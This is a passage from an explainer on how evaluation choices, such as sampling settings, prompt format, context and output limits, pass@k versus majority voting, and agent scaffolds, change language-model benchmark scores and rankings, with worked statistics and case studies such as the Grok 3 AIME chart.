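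Only the second term shrinks as $K$ grows. Take a model that always gets 70% of questions right, always gets 10% wrong, and has an even chance on the other 20%. Its expected score is 80%. On 198 questions, the standard error is 2.8 points with one run and 2.4 with either ten runs or a million. A single run on four times as many questions would reduce it to 1.4.

Repeated runs are more useful when a tester compares two setups on the same questions, because pairing the results already removes much of the error that comes from the choice of questions. Between two runs of the model just described, about 20 of the 198 answers would change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two scores could easily differ by 4 points even with an identical setup, so differences of several points between runs of gpt-oss are not surprising.

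### Sweeps on small reasoning models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured several of these effects before retesting other researchers' training methods. The published scores of 21 open reasoning models, they found, had been produced at temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and with 1 to 64 attempts per question. They then ran nine open models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, on the mathematics tests AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40) and MATH500 (500). They kept the temperature at 0.8, top-p at 0.9, and the output limit, software and hardware fixed, except when studying one of these settings. Most results are averages of ten runs on AIME and AMC and three on MATH500.

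The researchers first changed only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. Over 20 runs per model, scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME and 13 on AMC. The paper describes this variation as standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but independent answers to AIME's 30 problems can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points, so the upper figure must describe some wider spread. In the paper's main results, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 is mostly between 3 and 7 points, which is still large, since one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

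A model's average score varied by up to 15 points across eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. Higher temperatures tended to give better peak scores but more variation between runs. The same sweep for top-p changed scores by up to 8 points. Higher values generally gave better scores, with no extra variation between runs.

Part of these ranges is chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 or 6 points, an average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.6 to 1.9. The best and worst of eleven such averages would then differ by about 5 or 6 points even if the setting had no effect, and the largest gap across nine models and three tests would be bigger. So the 8-point range for top-p could be mostly noise, though the 15-point range for temperature is harder to explain by chance.

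Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the temperature and top-p that suit each model and then keeping them fixed across tests. The same noise makes this risky if researchers choose the settings using the questions on which they report the score. With these standard errors, reporting the best of eleven temperatures would add 2.5 to 3 points to a model's score by luck alone.

They also ran the same experiment on five computer clusters with different graphics processors and memory. On AIME, the average score of one 1.5-billion-parameter model varied by up to 8 points between clusters, and that of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B by up to 6. Hardware can matter because different processors may add numbers in a different order and round them slightly differently. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer then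 changes too. But there is no obvious reason why rounding should consistently help a particular model, and chance alone could explain a gap of about 4 points between the best and worst of five clusters.

Switching evaluation libraries had a smaller effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% on AIME in both lighteval and evalchemy. S1.1-7B scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other, but those are averages of only three runs, so chance could account for the difference.

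Averaging ten runs reduces the noise between runs, but not the error from having only 30 questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, so the average of ten runs has a standard error of 1.5 points. This standard error is enough for a claim about these 30 problems. A claim about contest mathematics in general also has to allow for the choice of problems, which adds an error of nearly 7 points by the formula above.

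### Prompt wording in older and newer models

Sclar and colleagues studied prompt formatting in 2023, before today's reasoning models existed. According to *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), they found open models highly sensitive to formatting changes that didn't alter the meaning of a few-shot prompt, and argued that a score from a single format can misrepresent a model. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing the separator between solved examples shifted accuracy by as much as 30 points.

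Prompt format often has more effect on whether the marking software can find an answer than on whether the model knows it. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) put questions from seven tasks into five formats and collected 140,000 answers from four models. Some models were far more sensitive to format than others, and much of the difference in accuracy correlated with the share of answers that the software could read. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions did worse without their chat template.

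Reasoning models seem much less sensitive to prompt wording on simple question-and-answer tests. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using three prompts: a plain request for the answer, a description of an expert instructor and a method for eliminating options, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and no model's overall score differed significantly between prompts.

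A non-significant result may only mean that the test was too small, so Ku also checked whether the data ruled out a difference of more than 2 points. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed every check. Two small models, which scored around 60%, passed none, so prompts may still matter for them. The strong models scored close to 100%, so no prompt could have raised their scores by much, and a harder test might reveal more sensitivity.

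Ku's results also include a false alarm. On a separate test of only 77 questions, one of the small models scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts, a statistically significant 17-point range. On the 1,037 questions, it scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7% with the same prompts. Even if the prompts make no difference, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of the eight models produces a result that extreme.

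Prompts can still matter for agents. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter system prompts raised scores on internal coding-agent tests by roughly 10–15% and reduced token use by 41–66%. OpenAI calls these figures directional and gives no details of the tests. Even so, they are some evidence that old prompts with repeated instructions can put a new model at a disadvantage.

Chance also affects prompt tuning. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the ranking of prompts changed with the random seed, even with 200 questions, and that the top prompt could change when the overall ranking looked stable. A developer who picks the top-scoring prompt from such a trial is therefore choosing partly by chance.

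### Do rankings survive a change of setup?

A new prompt changes the ranking only if it helps some models more than others by enough to close the gap between their scores. Studies from 2026 disagree about how often that happens, mainly because the score gaps between the models they tested differed in size.

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) looked for ranking reversals among three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5. They combined four prompt templates, three sampling settings, three numbers of solved examples and two ways of reading off the answer, which gave 48 workable setups on most benchmarks. For each pair of models, they counted the setups in which the model that usually scored lower scored higher. The table shows the pair with the most reversals on each benchmark, and how many of the six possible orders of the three models appeared in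 at least one setup.

| Benchmark | Subject | Setups in which the usual loser led | Orders that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 23 of 48 | 5 of 6 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 21 of 48 | 4 of 6 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 17 of 48 | 5 of 6 |
| XSTest | Needless refusals | 14 of 48 | 6 of 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 3 of 12 | 3 of 6 |

On XSTest, a tester could therefore have produced any ranking of the three models by choosing the setup. But as with Kendall's tau, tiny leads count as much as large ones, so two nearly equal models will show many reversals. Some reversals also come from switching between written answers and answer probabilities, which measure different things, as the MMLU example showed. On TruthfulQA, the highest figure fell from 48% of setups to 36% when only written answers were used, and the order never changed when only probabilities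 were used. Li and colleagues used about 300 questions per benchmark and compressed versions of the models, and they make no claims about larger or closed models.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, reports more reassuring results for 15 models. Changing the prompt moved some models by up to seven places in the overall ranking. But the typical model's score changed by only 0.034 between prompts, about a seventh of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Most of the changes in rank were in the middle of the table, where a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model past several others. The strong models stayed above the weak ones with every prompt.

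The effect also varies by task. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions to a judge model. On one set of factual questions, models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons between wordings, but on a dialogue test they never did. Each task had only 100 samples, too few to separate models within several points of each other. In *GYROval* (2026), changing the temperature affected the ranking of eleven models less than changing the language or theme of the questions did. That test measures cultural values, though, so its result may not carry over to tests with right and wrong answers.

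The larger a model's lead, the less likely a change of prompt is to reverse it. Suppose that switching prompts changes the gap between two models by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. If these changes follow a bell curve centered on zero, a 1-point lead will reverse about 31% of the time, a 4-point lead about 2% of the time, and a 6-point lead about once in 700 switches.

Testers can also check how firmly their own questions support a ranking. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) ranked eight open models by how consistently they identified the structure of a written prompt when given it several times. He then bootstrapped the ranking 10,000 times, each time drawing a new set of prompts at random from the original 22, with repeats allowed, and rescoring every model on that set. The last-place model stayed there in 99% of the usable draws, and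 the one above it kept its place in 86%. The top two kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. Sarkar could therefore say with confidence which model was least consistent, but not which was most consistent. The task is unusual, the sample is small, and the first-place model had completed only three of the prompts.

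## What happens when one model may read more, write more or try more often?

Testers may allow one model a longer input, a longer answer or more attempts than another, sometimes because the models' own limits differ and sometimes by choice. These allowances limit how much work a model can do on a question and can change its score far more than a new prompt does, yet they often appear only in a footnote to the results table.

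### How much of the document does the model read?

A model's context window has to hold both the input and the answer, so

$$\text{longest input} = \text{context window} - \text{output limit}$$

A model with a context window of 128,000 tokens, 32,000 of them reserved for output, can read 96,000 tokens. If a document is longer, the tester has to shorten it, skip the question or record a failure. *MÖVE*, the German public-administration benchmark, cuts off the end of the document. It also reserves more room for the answers of reasoning models, so a reasoning model may read less of a document than an ordinary model with the same window. *MÖVE* acknowledges that its policy penalizes models with short windows.

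Shortening a document may remove the passage that contains the answer, but it also leaves the model less text to search, which usually helps. In *CL-bench* (2026), a test of learning from supplied documents, every model did worse as the documents got longer. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) tries to separate the two effects by shortening the same test samples in two ways.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LongBench Pro*, gave 46 models questions about documents of six lengths, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. When a document was too long for a model, they removed text from the middle. GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has an advertised window of 198,000 tokens, so they tried it with inputs of up to 190,000 tokens and again with a limit of 120,000. These are its scores out of 100 with reasoning switched off:

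| Longest input allowed | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190k tokens | 53.7 | 50.8 | 51.9 | 45.6 | 37.7 | 2.6 | 40.4 |
| 120k tokens | 54.0 | 49.9 | 52.3 | 46.2 | 38.7 | 34.1 | 45.9 |

On the longest documents, GLM-4.6 did far better with its input limited to 120,000 tokens, because its output became unstable as the input approached 190,000. It outscores the older GLM-4.5, which averaged 43.0, only with the shorter input. Chen and colleagues used the 120,000-token limit in their main results. That is sensible for measuring what the model can do, but a customer who relied on the advertised context window would get the weaker performance.

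In the same benchmark, raising a model's output limit left less room for the document. Models with 256,000-token windows could write 32,000 tokens when reasoning, while most of the others could write only 8,000. MiniMax-M2 wrote far more than 8,000 tokens in 538 of its 4,500 answers, so Chen and colleagues gave it, GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 the higher output limit and a shorter input. DeepSeek-V3.1 kept the 8,000-token limit and scored 66.2, compared with 67.8 for V3.2. The output limit may explain some of that small gap.

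A large context window doesn't guarantee a good score. MiniMax-Text-01, with an advertised window of 4 million tokens, could read every document whole but scored 45.0. Nine models with 128,000-token windows scored higher, even though they read only part of the longest documents.

Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) deals with unequal context windows by reporting two scores on MRCR v2, a test in which the model must find and reproduce a particular passage from a very long conversation. The first is a cumulative score for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, which Google DeepMind computed for every model in the table. The second covers only inputs of a million tokens and is reported for Gemini alone, because those inputs did not fit in the other models' context windows.

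Readers can rank the models only by the 128k score. The 1M score is useful to a customer with inputs of that size, but a blank cell beside it doesn't show how well a rival handles the longest input it does accept. The difference between Gemini's two scores also doesn't measure the effect of length alone, because only the cumulative score includes short inputs.

Agents can fill a context window even when the original task is short, because every command they run adds text. In *K-Bench* (2026), which gave agents real scientific requests, 224 of 1,602 runs ended at the context limit. Nemotron 3 Ultra hit the limit on 64.6% of its runs, and the top four models on 3.9% or less. Window size did not predict how often models ran out of space. The model with the smallest window, about 262,000 tokens, ran out on 7.9% of runs, while Grok 4.5 ran out on 11.2% with 500,000 tokens. Agents that made many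 failed or repeated tool calls used up the space faster. Giving every model the same window would not have equalized the results, because some of the difference comes from skill.

### How an output limit produces wrong answers

When the output limit cuts an answer off, the marking software normally counts the question as wrong. Let $F(L)$ be the share of answers that a model finishes within $L$ tokens, and $A(L)$ its accuracy on those. Its score is then

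$$s(L) = F(L) \times A(L)$$

A model that finishes 60% of its answers and gets 90% of those right scores 54%, less than a terse model that finishes every answer and gets 60% right.

In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4, an ordinary model, scored 78.9% with about 379 tokens per answer, while Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.2% with about 6,066. A limit of 1,024 tokens cut the reasoning model's score to 53.5%, while the scores of ordinary models stayed fairly stable. The drop can be larger on harder problems. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), lowering one small model's limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048 reduced its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93% of its answers hit the limit.

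Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, ran four open models at seven output limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The leader changed on all three of their benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Output limit | Leader | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | Llama 3.3 70B, 62.4% | gpt-oss-20b, 48.6% |
| GSM8K | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 94.9% | Qwen3 32B, 91.7% |
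| MATH-500 | 1,024 | Llama 3.3 70B, 63.3% | gpt-oss-20b, 48.2% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 70.8% | Llama 3.3 70B, 67.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 512 | Llama 3 8B, 21.2% | Llama 3.3 70B, 13.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4,096 | gpt-oss-20b, 51.0% | Llama 3.3 70B, 50.0% |

The final leads on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond could be due to chance, but the disappearance of Llama's 15-point lead on MATH-500 is too large a change for chance to explain. The smallest model came first on GPQA-Diamond because it finished more of its answers, but this means little because its score of 21.2% is below the 25% expected from guessing. These limits are much lower than a careful tester would now choose for a reasoning model, so the table is more useful for showing how limits can affect rankings than for describing current leaderboards.

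Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that 3–19% of questions, depending on the model and test, went from right to wrong at some point as the output limit rose, even among finished answers. They attribute this to overthinking, which is doubtful because they used temperature zero and an output limit only cuts text off. An answer that ends within 1,000 tokens should therefore be the same under a limit of 4,000. The changes more likely come from the variation between runs that remains even at temperature zero.

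Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the output limit for three small reasoning models, DeepScaleR-1.5B and the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, on three mathematics tests. Lower limits reduced scores, especially on problems with long solutions, and the size of the loss depended on the model and the test. The limits in the papers they surveyed ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. They recommend a limit high enough to avoid cutting answers off, but they could not use the same limit for every model. In their retests, models built on Qwen2.5-Math got 4,096 tokens and the rest got 32,768.

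### How much room is enough?

Beyond some point, raising the token limit makes little difference. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. In another, with 1,319 questions, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved no answers and harmed one, and average use rose by only 2.9 tokens.

The output limit at which scores stop rising depends on the test. The four reasoning models in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reached a 32,768-token limit on 7–11% of their answers to AIME problems but on less than 1% for MATH-500. Epoch AI left three providers with lower limits out of its GPQA-Diamond comparison because gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens on that test. Some providers also cut answers off below their advertised limit, even when the request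 set a higher limit, so the limit in a paper's methods section may not be the one that applied.

A higher token limit doesn't turn every unfinished answer into a correct one. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) raised the limit for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens, and most of the answers that had exceeded the old limit exceeded the new one too. Epoch AI occasionally saw models repeat part of an answer until they ran out of tokens. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that answers close to 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, but long answers that finished were also wrong more often than short ones. If a model scores 60% and the limit cuts off another 10% of its answers, a higher limit can add at most 10 points and will probably add fewer.

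Leaving out unfinished answers raises a model's score, because a model tends to finish the easier questions. In the MATH-500 results above, gpt-oss-20b led at 4,096 tokens when unfinished answers counted as wrong, but Qwen3 32B led with 86.7% on the questions that all four models finished. K-Bench's developers keep runs that hit the context limit in the score because removing them would mainly raise the weakest systems' scores.

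Counting unfinished answers as wrong, rather than leaving them out, does not always affect the conclusion. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) gave GPT-5 binary addition problems at medium reasoning effort, and 3–25% of its answers ran out of tokens, depending on how the problems were written. Leaving those answers out would have raised accuracy by up to 0.58 on a 0–1 scale at some problem sizes, but would not have changed GPT-5's grade on any task. A table that counts unfinished answers as wrong and gives their share in a separate column lets readers calculate accuracy either way.

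### Reasoning effort and the price of a score

Two models with the same output limit may do very different amounts of reasoning because of their reasoning-effort settings. Names such as "high" and "max" don't stand for a standard amount of reasoning, and one model's highest setting may use several times as many tokens as another's. In the Gemini 3.5 Flash report, Google DeepMind gives rivals' scores at their maximum settings where their developers had published them, and otherwise uses the best reasoning result available. This is generous to the rivals on accuracy, but it leaves out the cost of the extra reasoning.

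Effort can also matter more on some tasks than on others. In *CL-bench*, higher effort significantly helped more of the models when the documents were long. A comparison at low effort may therefore produce different results from one at high effort, and the difference may grow with document length.

A graph of score against cost shows readers how much money each score took. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, wants every benchmark report to show both. It argues that developers can buy extra accuracy, and it calls accuracy scores without costs "marketing, not science". Artificial Analysis plots its Intelligence Index against cost per task, so readers who see Claude Fable 5.2 in first place also see how expensive it is. It also charts the time each task takes.

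Such a graph lets readers rule out some models whatever their budget. In the arithmetic study above, Phi-4 was more accurate than Phi-4-reasoning and used about a sixteenth as many tokens, so it was the better choice at any budget. The remaining models form the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both price and score. The choice among them depends on how much a buyer will pay for a few more points. Showing each model at several effort settings helps, since a graph with one point per model may compare one developer's cheapest setting with another's most expensive.

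### Several attempts at each question

Testers usually estimate pass@k by collecting $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, and counting the number $c$ that are right. The share of all groups of $k$ answers that contain at least one right answer is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The tester averages this over all questions. If 3 of 10 answers to a question are right, pass@5 is $1 - 21/252$, or 91.7%. Putting the observed 30% into the simpler formula $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 83.2%. The simpler formula's estimates are too low on average because it allows the same answer to be drawn twice. Dodge and colleagues' formula for the best of several trials is too low on average for the same reason.

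Majority vote depends on which wrong answers a model gives as well as how often it gives them. Suppose that a model is right with probability $p$ on each attempt and that all its mistakes are the same wrong answer. For an odd number of attempts, the right answer wins the vote with probability

$$\text{maj@}k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j}\, p^{\,j}(1-p)^{k-j}$$

With five independent attempts, the three measures come out as follows:

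| One attempt (pass@1) | Majority vote of five | Any of five (pass@5) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 83% |
| 60% | 68% | 99% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |

A model with a 60% chance of answering each question correctly can score 60% with one try, 68% with a majority vote over five tries, or 99% with pass@5, which counts a question as solved if any of the five tries is right. Majority vote widens the gap between this model and an 80% model, while pass@5 almost eliminates it. For a 30% model, voting lowers the score if the wrong tries all give the same answer, because that answer usually wins. If the wrong answers were all different, two matching right answers would be enough to win.

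The choice of measure can also change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose model A always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, while model B has a 40% chance of solving each question on any attempt. A leads by 50% to 40% on one attempt, but B leads by 92% to 50% on pass@5.

Pass@k is a realistic measure when there is a way to check which answer is right, such as software tests or a proof checker. A patient who receives five different diagnoses has no such check. Majority vote doesn't need a checker, but it needs answers that software can match, such as numbers or letters, so it works poorly for essays.

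Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3 Deep Think (February 2026) uses pass@1 by default but pass@8 for every model on a test of condensed-matter physics. This treats the models alike, but readers can't compare the physics scores with pass@1 results from elsewhere. Even pass@1 needs a definition, because a service could run several lines of reasoning in parallel and submit one answer. Google DeepMind's May report defines "single attempt" settings as ones that allow neither majority voting nor parallel computation.

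### Gemini Ultra's 32 samples

The dispute over Gemini Ultra's MMLU score in December 2023 was partly about how many attempts the model got at each question. The method behind Google's headline figure sampled 32 chains of reasoning per question. If enough of them agreed, the software submitted their answer. Otherwise it submitted the model's most likely answer without reasoning.

Google's technical report gave results for both models under this method and under ordinary five-shot prompting, in per cent:

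| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples, one answer | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 32 samples with reasoning | 90.0 | 87.3 |

Google's announcement compared its own model's score of 90.0 on MMLU with the other model's 86.4, a lead of 3.6 points. With 32 samples for both models, the lead is 2.7. Google could fairly have claimed first place with 32 samples, but that is a narrower claim than having the better model on MMLU, and Google had developed the sampling method for its own model.

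### Grok 3's 64 attempts

In February 2025, xAI announced Grok 3 with a chart of scores on AIME 2025, that year's edition of the American contest. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) attributes the top score of 93.3% to "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", a majority vote of 64 answers. An OpenAI employee objected that the chart compared this with a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. Data Phoenix, a technology newsletter, gives these figures:

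| Model | One attempt | Majority vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82.0% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6% | Not in the chart |

On AIME, Grok 3 scored 6.7 points higher than o3-mini when Grok 3 voted over 64 attempts and o3-mini had one, but 9.3 points lower when each had one attempt. The order of xAI's own two models also depended on the measure. The chart had no 64-attempt score for o3-mini, so readers could not compare the models with voting for both. AIME is so short that the 9.3-point gap is about three problems, which is weak evidence about contest mathematics in general.

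Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called the accusation "Completely Wrong" and replied, "We just used the same method you guys used", LatestLY reported. OpenAI had published a chart that mixed single attempts with majority votes. But according to Data Phoenix, OpenAI gave the 64 attempts to its older model, o1, to show that o3-mini could beat it with only one. That unequal budget strengthened OpenAI's claim because it put the promoted model at a disadvantage, whereas the one in xAI's chart favored the promoted model.

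xAI had labeled the method in its post, so it did not hide the voting altogether. The newsletter Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* noted, however, that readers could not work out the cost of each result without exact details of the shaded parts of the bars. The votes may also have distracted from a better argument. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode outperformed o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, GPQA and the programming test LiveCodeBench.

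### Equal tokens, equal money or equal time?

Three invented models show how the unit of a matched budget can decide the winner. A charges $40 per million output tokens and writes 100 tokens a second. B charges $5 and writes 50 a second, and C charges $20 and writes 400. The table shows how many tokens each can write per question under three limits, and the score it would get:

| Limit per question | A | B | C |
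|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens, **75%** | 10,000 tokens, 60% | 10,000 tokens, 65% |
| 10 cents | 2,500 tokens, 52% | 20,000 tokens, **70%** | 5,000 tokens, 50% |
| 60 seconds | 6,000 tokens, 65% | 3,000 tokens, 35% | 24,000 tokens, **78%** |

One model may score highest when all are given equal tokens, another when they are given equal money, and a third when they are given equal time. A researcher comparing reasoning methods on one model may prefer equal tokens, because neither prices nor server speeds then affect the result. Tokens are a poorer unit for comparing different models, since each model may split the same text differently and a token from a large model usually takes more computation. Someone paying for a million answers should compare models at equal cost. Someone waiting at a screen cares about time, and running 64 attempts in parallel may take little longer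 than running one, though it costs about 64 times as much.

Matching the budget can remove the apparent advantage of an elaborate method. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) counted the computation used by several reasoning strategies, including debates between copies of a model, and found that a simple majority vote was highly competitive. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which a model criticizes and revises its own work, perform worse than repeated sampling given the same number of tokens, on models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A paper that compares such a method with one plain attempt credits the method with gains that extra attempts alone might have produced. The same problem arises when reinforcement learning papers give their new model a larger budget than the baseline.

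An equal average is also different from an equal limit. A model that averages 2,000 tokens can use 500 on an easy problem and 6,000 on a hard one, but a limit of 2,000 would rule out the longer answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends choosing limits from the measured lengths of answers and calculating costs from the tokens that models use. For a comparison of ability, this means running a short trial with every model, then setting a limit high enough for the one with the longest answers. For a comparison under a fixed budget, the limit has to stay the same even if some models reach it before they finish.

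A tester who limits how many tokens models may write should also decide whether the models may adapt to the limit. *Broken Chains* (2026) allowed four models only 10% of the tokens they normally need for AIME problems. The OpenAI and DeepSeek models scored 0%, while Grok kept 83%. Gemini scored 17% with its reasoning cut short but 67% when it answered without reasoning, so a tester who only cut off its output would have greatly underestimated what it could do with few tokens.

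## How much of an agent's score belongs to the model?

An agent may call its model hundreds of times on one task. The scaffold controls what the model reads before each call and what happens to its reply, so either the model or the scaffold may cause a task to fail. Studies from 2026 show that a scaffold can help one model much more than another, though this happens less often than the most quoted figures suggest.

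### What the scaffold does at each step

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a test of agents on medical tasks, divides a scaffold into three procedures. $C$ builds the text that the model reads, $U$ carries out the action that the model chooses, and $T$ decides when to stop. If $s_t$ is the state of the task after $t$ steps, including the files and the history so far, each step runs like this:

$$c_t = C(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad (o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

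Here $\pi$ is the model, which reads $c_t$ and chooses action $a_t$. Then $U$ returns the result $o_t$ and the new state, and the loop repeats until $T$ ends it. The model receives nothing that $C$ leaves out.

An agent's system prompt can affect its score. Suppose an agent has to repair a program that confuses the day and the month in dates. Without a warning in the prompt, it might fix the dates but also rename a function that the benchmark's tests call by its old name, and the tests would then fail. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, its prompt is meant to prevent such failures by telling models not to modify the tests.

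The agent also needs tools to find the function and change it. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the tools in the SWE-agent scaffold: a viewer that shows 100 lines of a file at a time, a search command, and an editor that checks the code for errors. When Brand and Denain ran the benchmark with these tools, some models often failed tasks because they could not call the tools correctly.

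A scaffold that shortens the agent's growing history may drop details such as a date format the agent found 50 steps earlier, while one that keeps the full history may fill the context window. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B on 45 hard tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold that keeps the full history, and 11 attempts ended because the history no longer fit. Two scaffolds that shorten the history lost at most one attempt this way. Most of the 11 attempts were on tasks that the model also failed in the other scaffolds, so filling the window probably lowered its score only slightly.

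A scaffold with a time limit on commands stops a test command that hangs and reports the failure, so the model can try something else. The scaffold PI sets no such limit by default, and *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 34 PI runs that stayed stuck on their final command. PI also ends a run when the output limit cuts off a reply, whereas the scaffold openJiuwen asks the model to continue. openJiuwen did this in 100 runs, 48 of which later earned some credit.

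A scaffold's stopping rule can end a run just before the model makes the repair. On the task payments-pipeline-fix, Kimi K3 had worked out a design but sent the same faulty edit command four times, and OpenHands ended the run for repetition before the model had written any code. The same design passed in two other scaffolds, PI and openJiuwen.

### How large are the effects on SWE-bench Verified?

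Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. It does not specify the unit, but these are almost certainly percentage points, so the 15% difference would be 75 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. In an earlier review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain wrote that a good scaffold can add "up to 20%" and gave GPT-4o's rise from 23% to 33.2% as an example. That rise is 10.2 points but a relative increase of 44%, so their 20% cannot be a relative figure. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also treats the 11 and 15 as points.

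The benchmark's public leaderboard shows a similar spread. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports a median gap of 15.6 points between a model's best and worst scaffold, and 12.0 points between a scaffold's best and worst model. But people choose which combinations to submit, and they submit them at different dates. Even repeat entries with the same model and scaffold had a median range of 5.4 points. In one case, the scores seem to differ because the scaffold had changed.

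An agent's score also varies between runs of the same model and scaffold. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. A gain of 2 or 3 points in a single run is therefore weak evidence that a new scaffold is better.

The top models on this benchmark now have little room to improve, so effects as large as Epoch AI's are less likely among them. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) results from September, the top eight models scored between 93.4% and 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent. A better scaffold could add at most 6.6 points to any of these scores, although a bad one could still lower them by many points.

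### Do some models gain more than others?

As with prompts, a new scaffold can change the ranking only if it helps some models more than others. Zhang and colleagues cite a case from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents, in which a new scaffold changed two models' scores but not their order. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, moving from SWE-agent to a general-purpose scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so Claude's lead stayed at 22 points.

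Other pairs of models respond very differently to the same change. Li and colleagues ran five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. One was a 63-task selection from Terminal-Bench 4, a test of difficult command-line work. These are the scores of two of the models, in per cent:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | −12.7 |
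| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | −30.2 |

Claude's lead in OpenHands is five tasks, which is less than one standard error if the two results are independent, so Claude may not be better there. GPT's 19-task lead in PI is more than three standard errors. The 38-point change between these two scaffolds is also about three standard errors. Chance is unlikely to explain all of that change, even though it is the largest for this pair of models and Li and colleagues scored only one run per task.

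The models' behavior in the logs may explain why the scaffolds suit different models. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on most commands in PI, so it did not need the scaffold to set them. Kimi K3 often sent faulty commands and scored highest in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, 5.6 to 11.1 points above its score in the next-best scaffold.

Liu and Han found much smaller differences. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and had the advantage of repeating many of the runs with nothing changed. In the median comparison on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same as a plain rerun, while switching models changed 26%. They also ran four of the models on 445 of the remaining tasks, and could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

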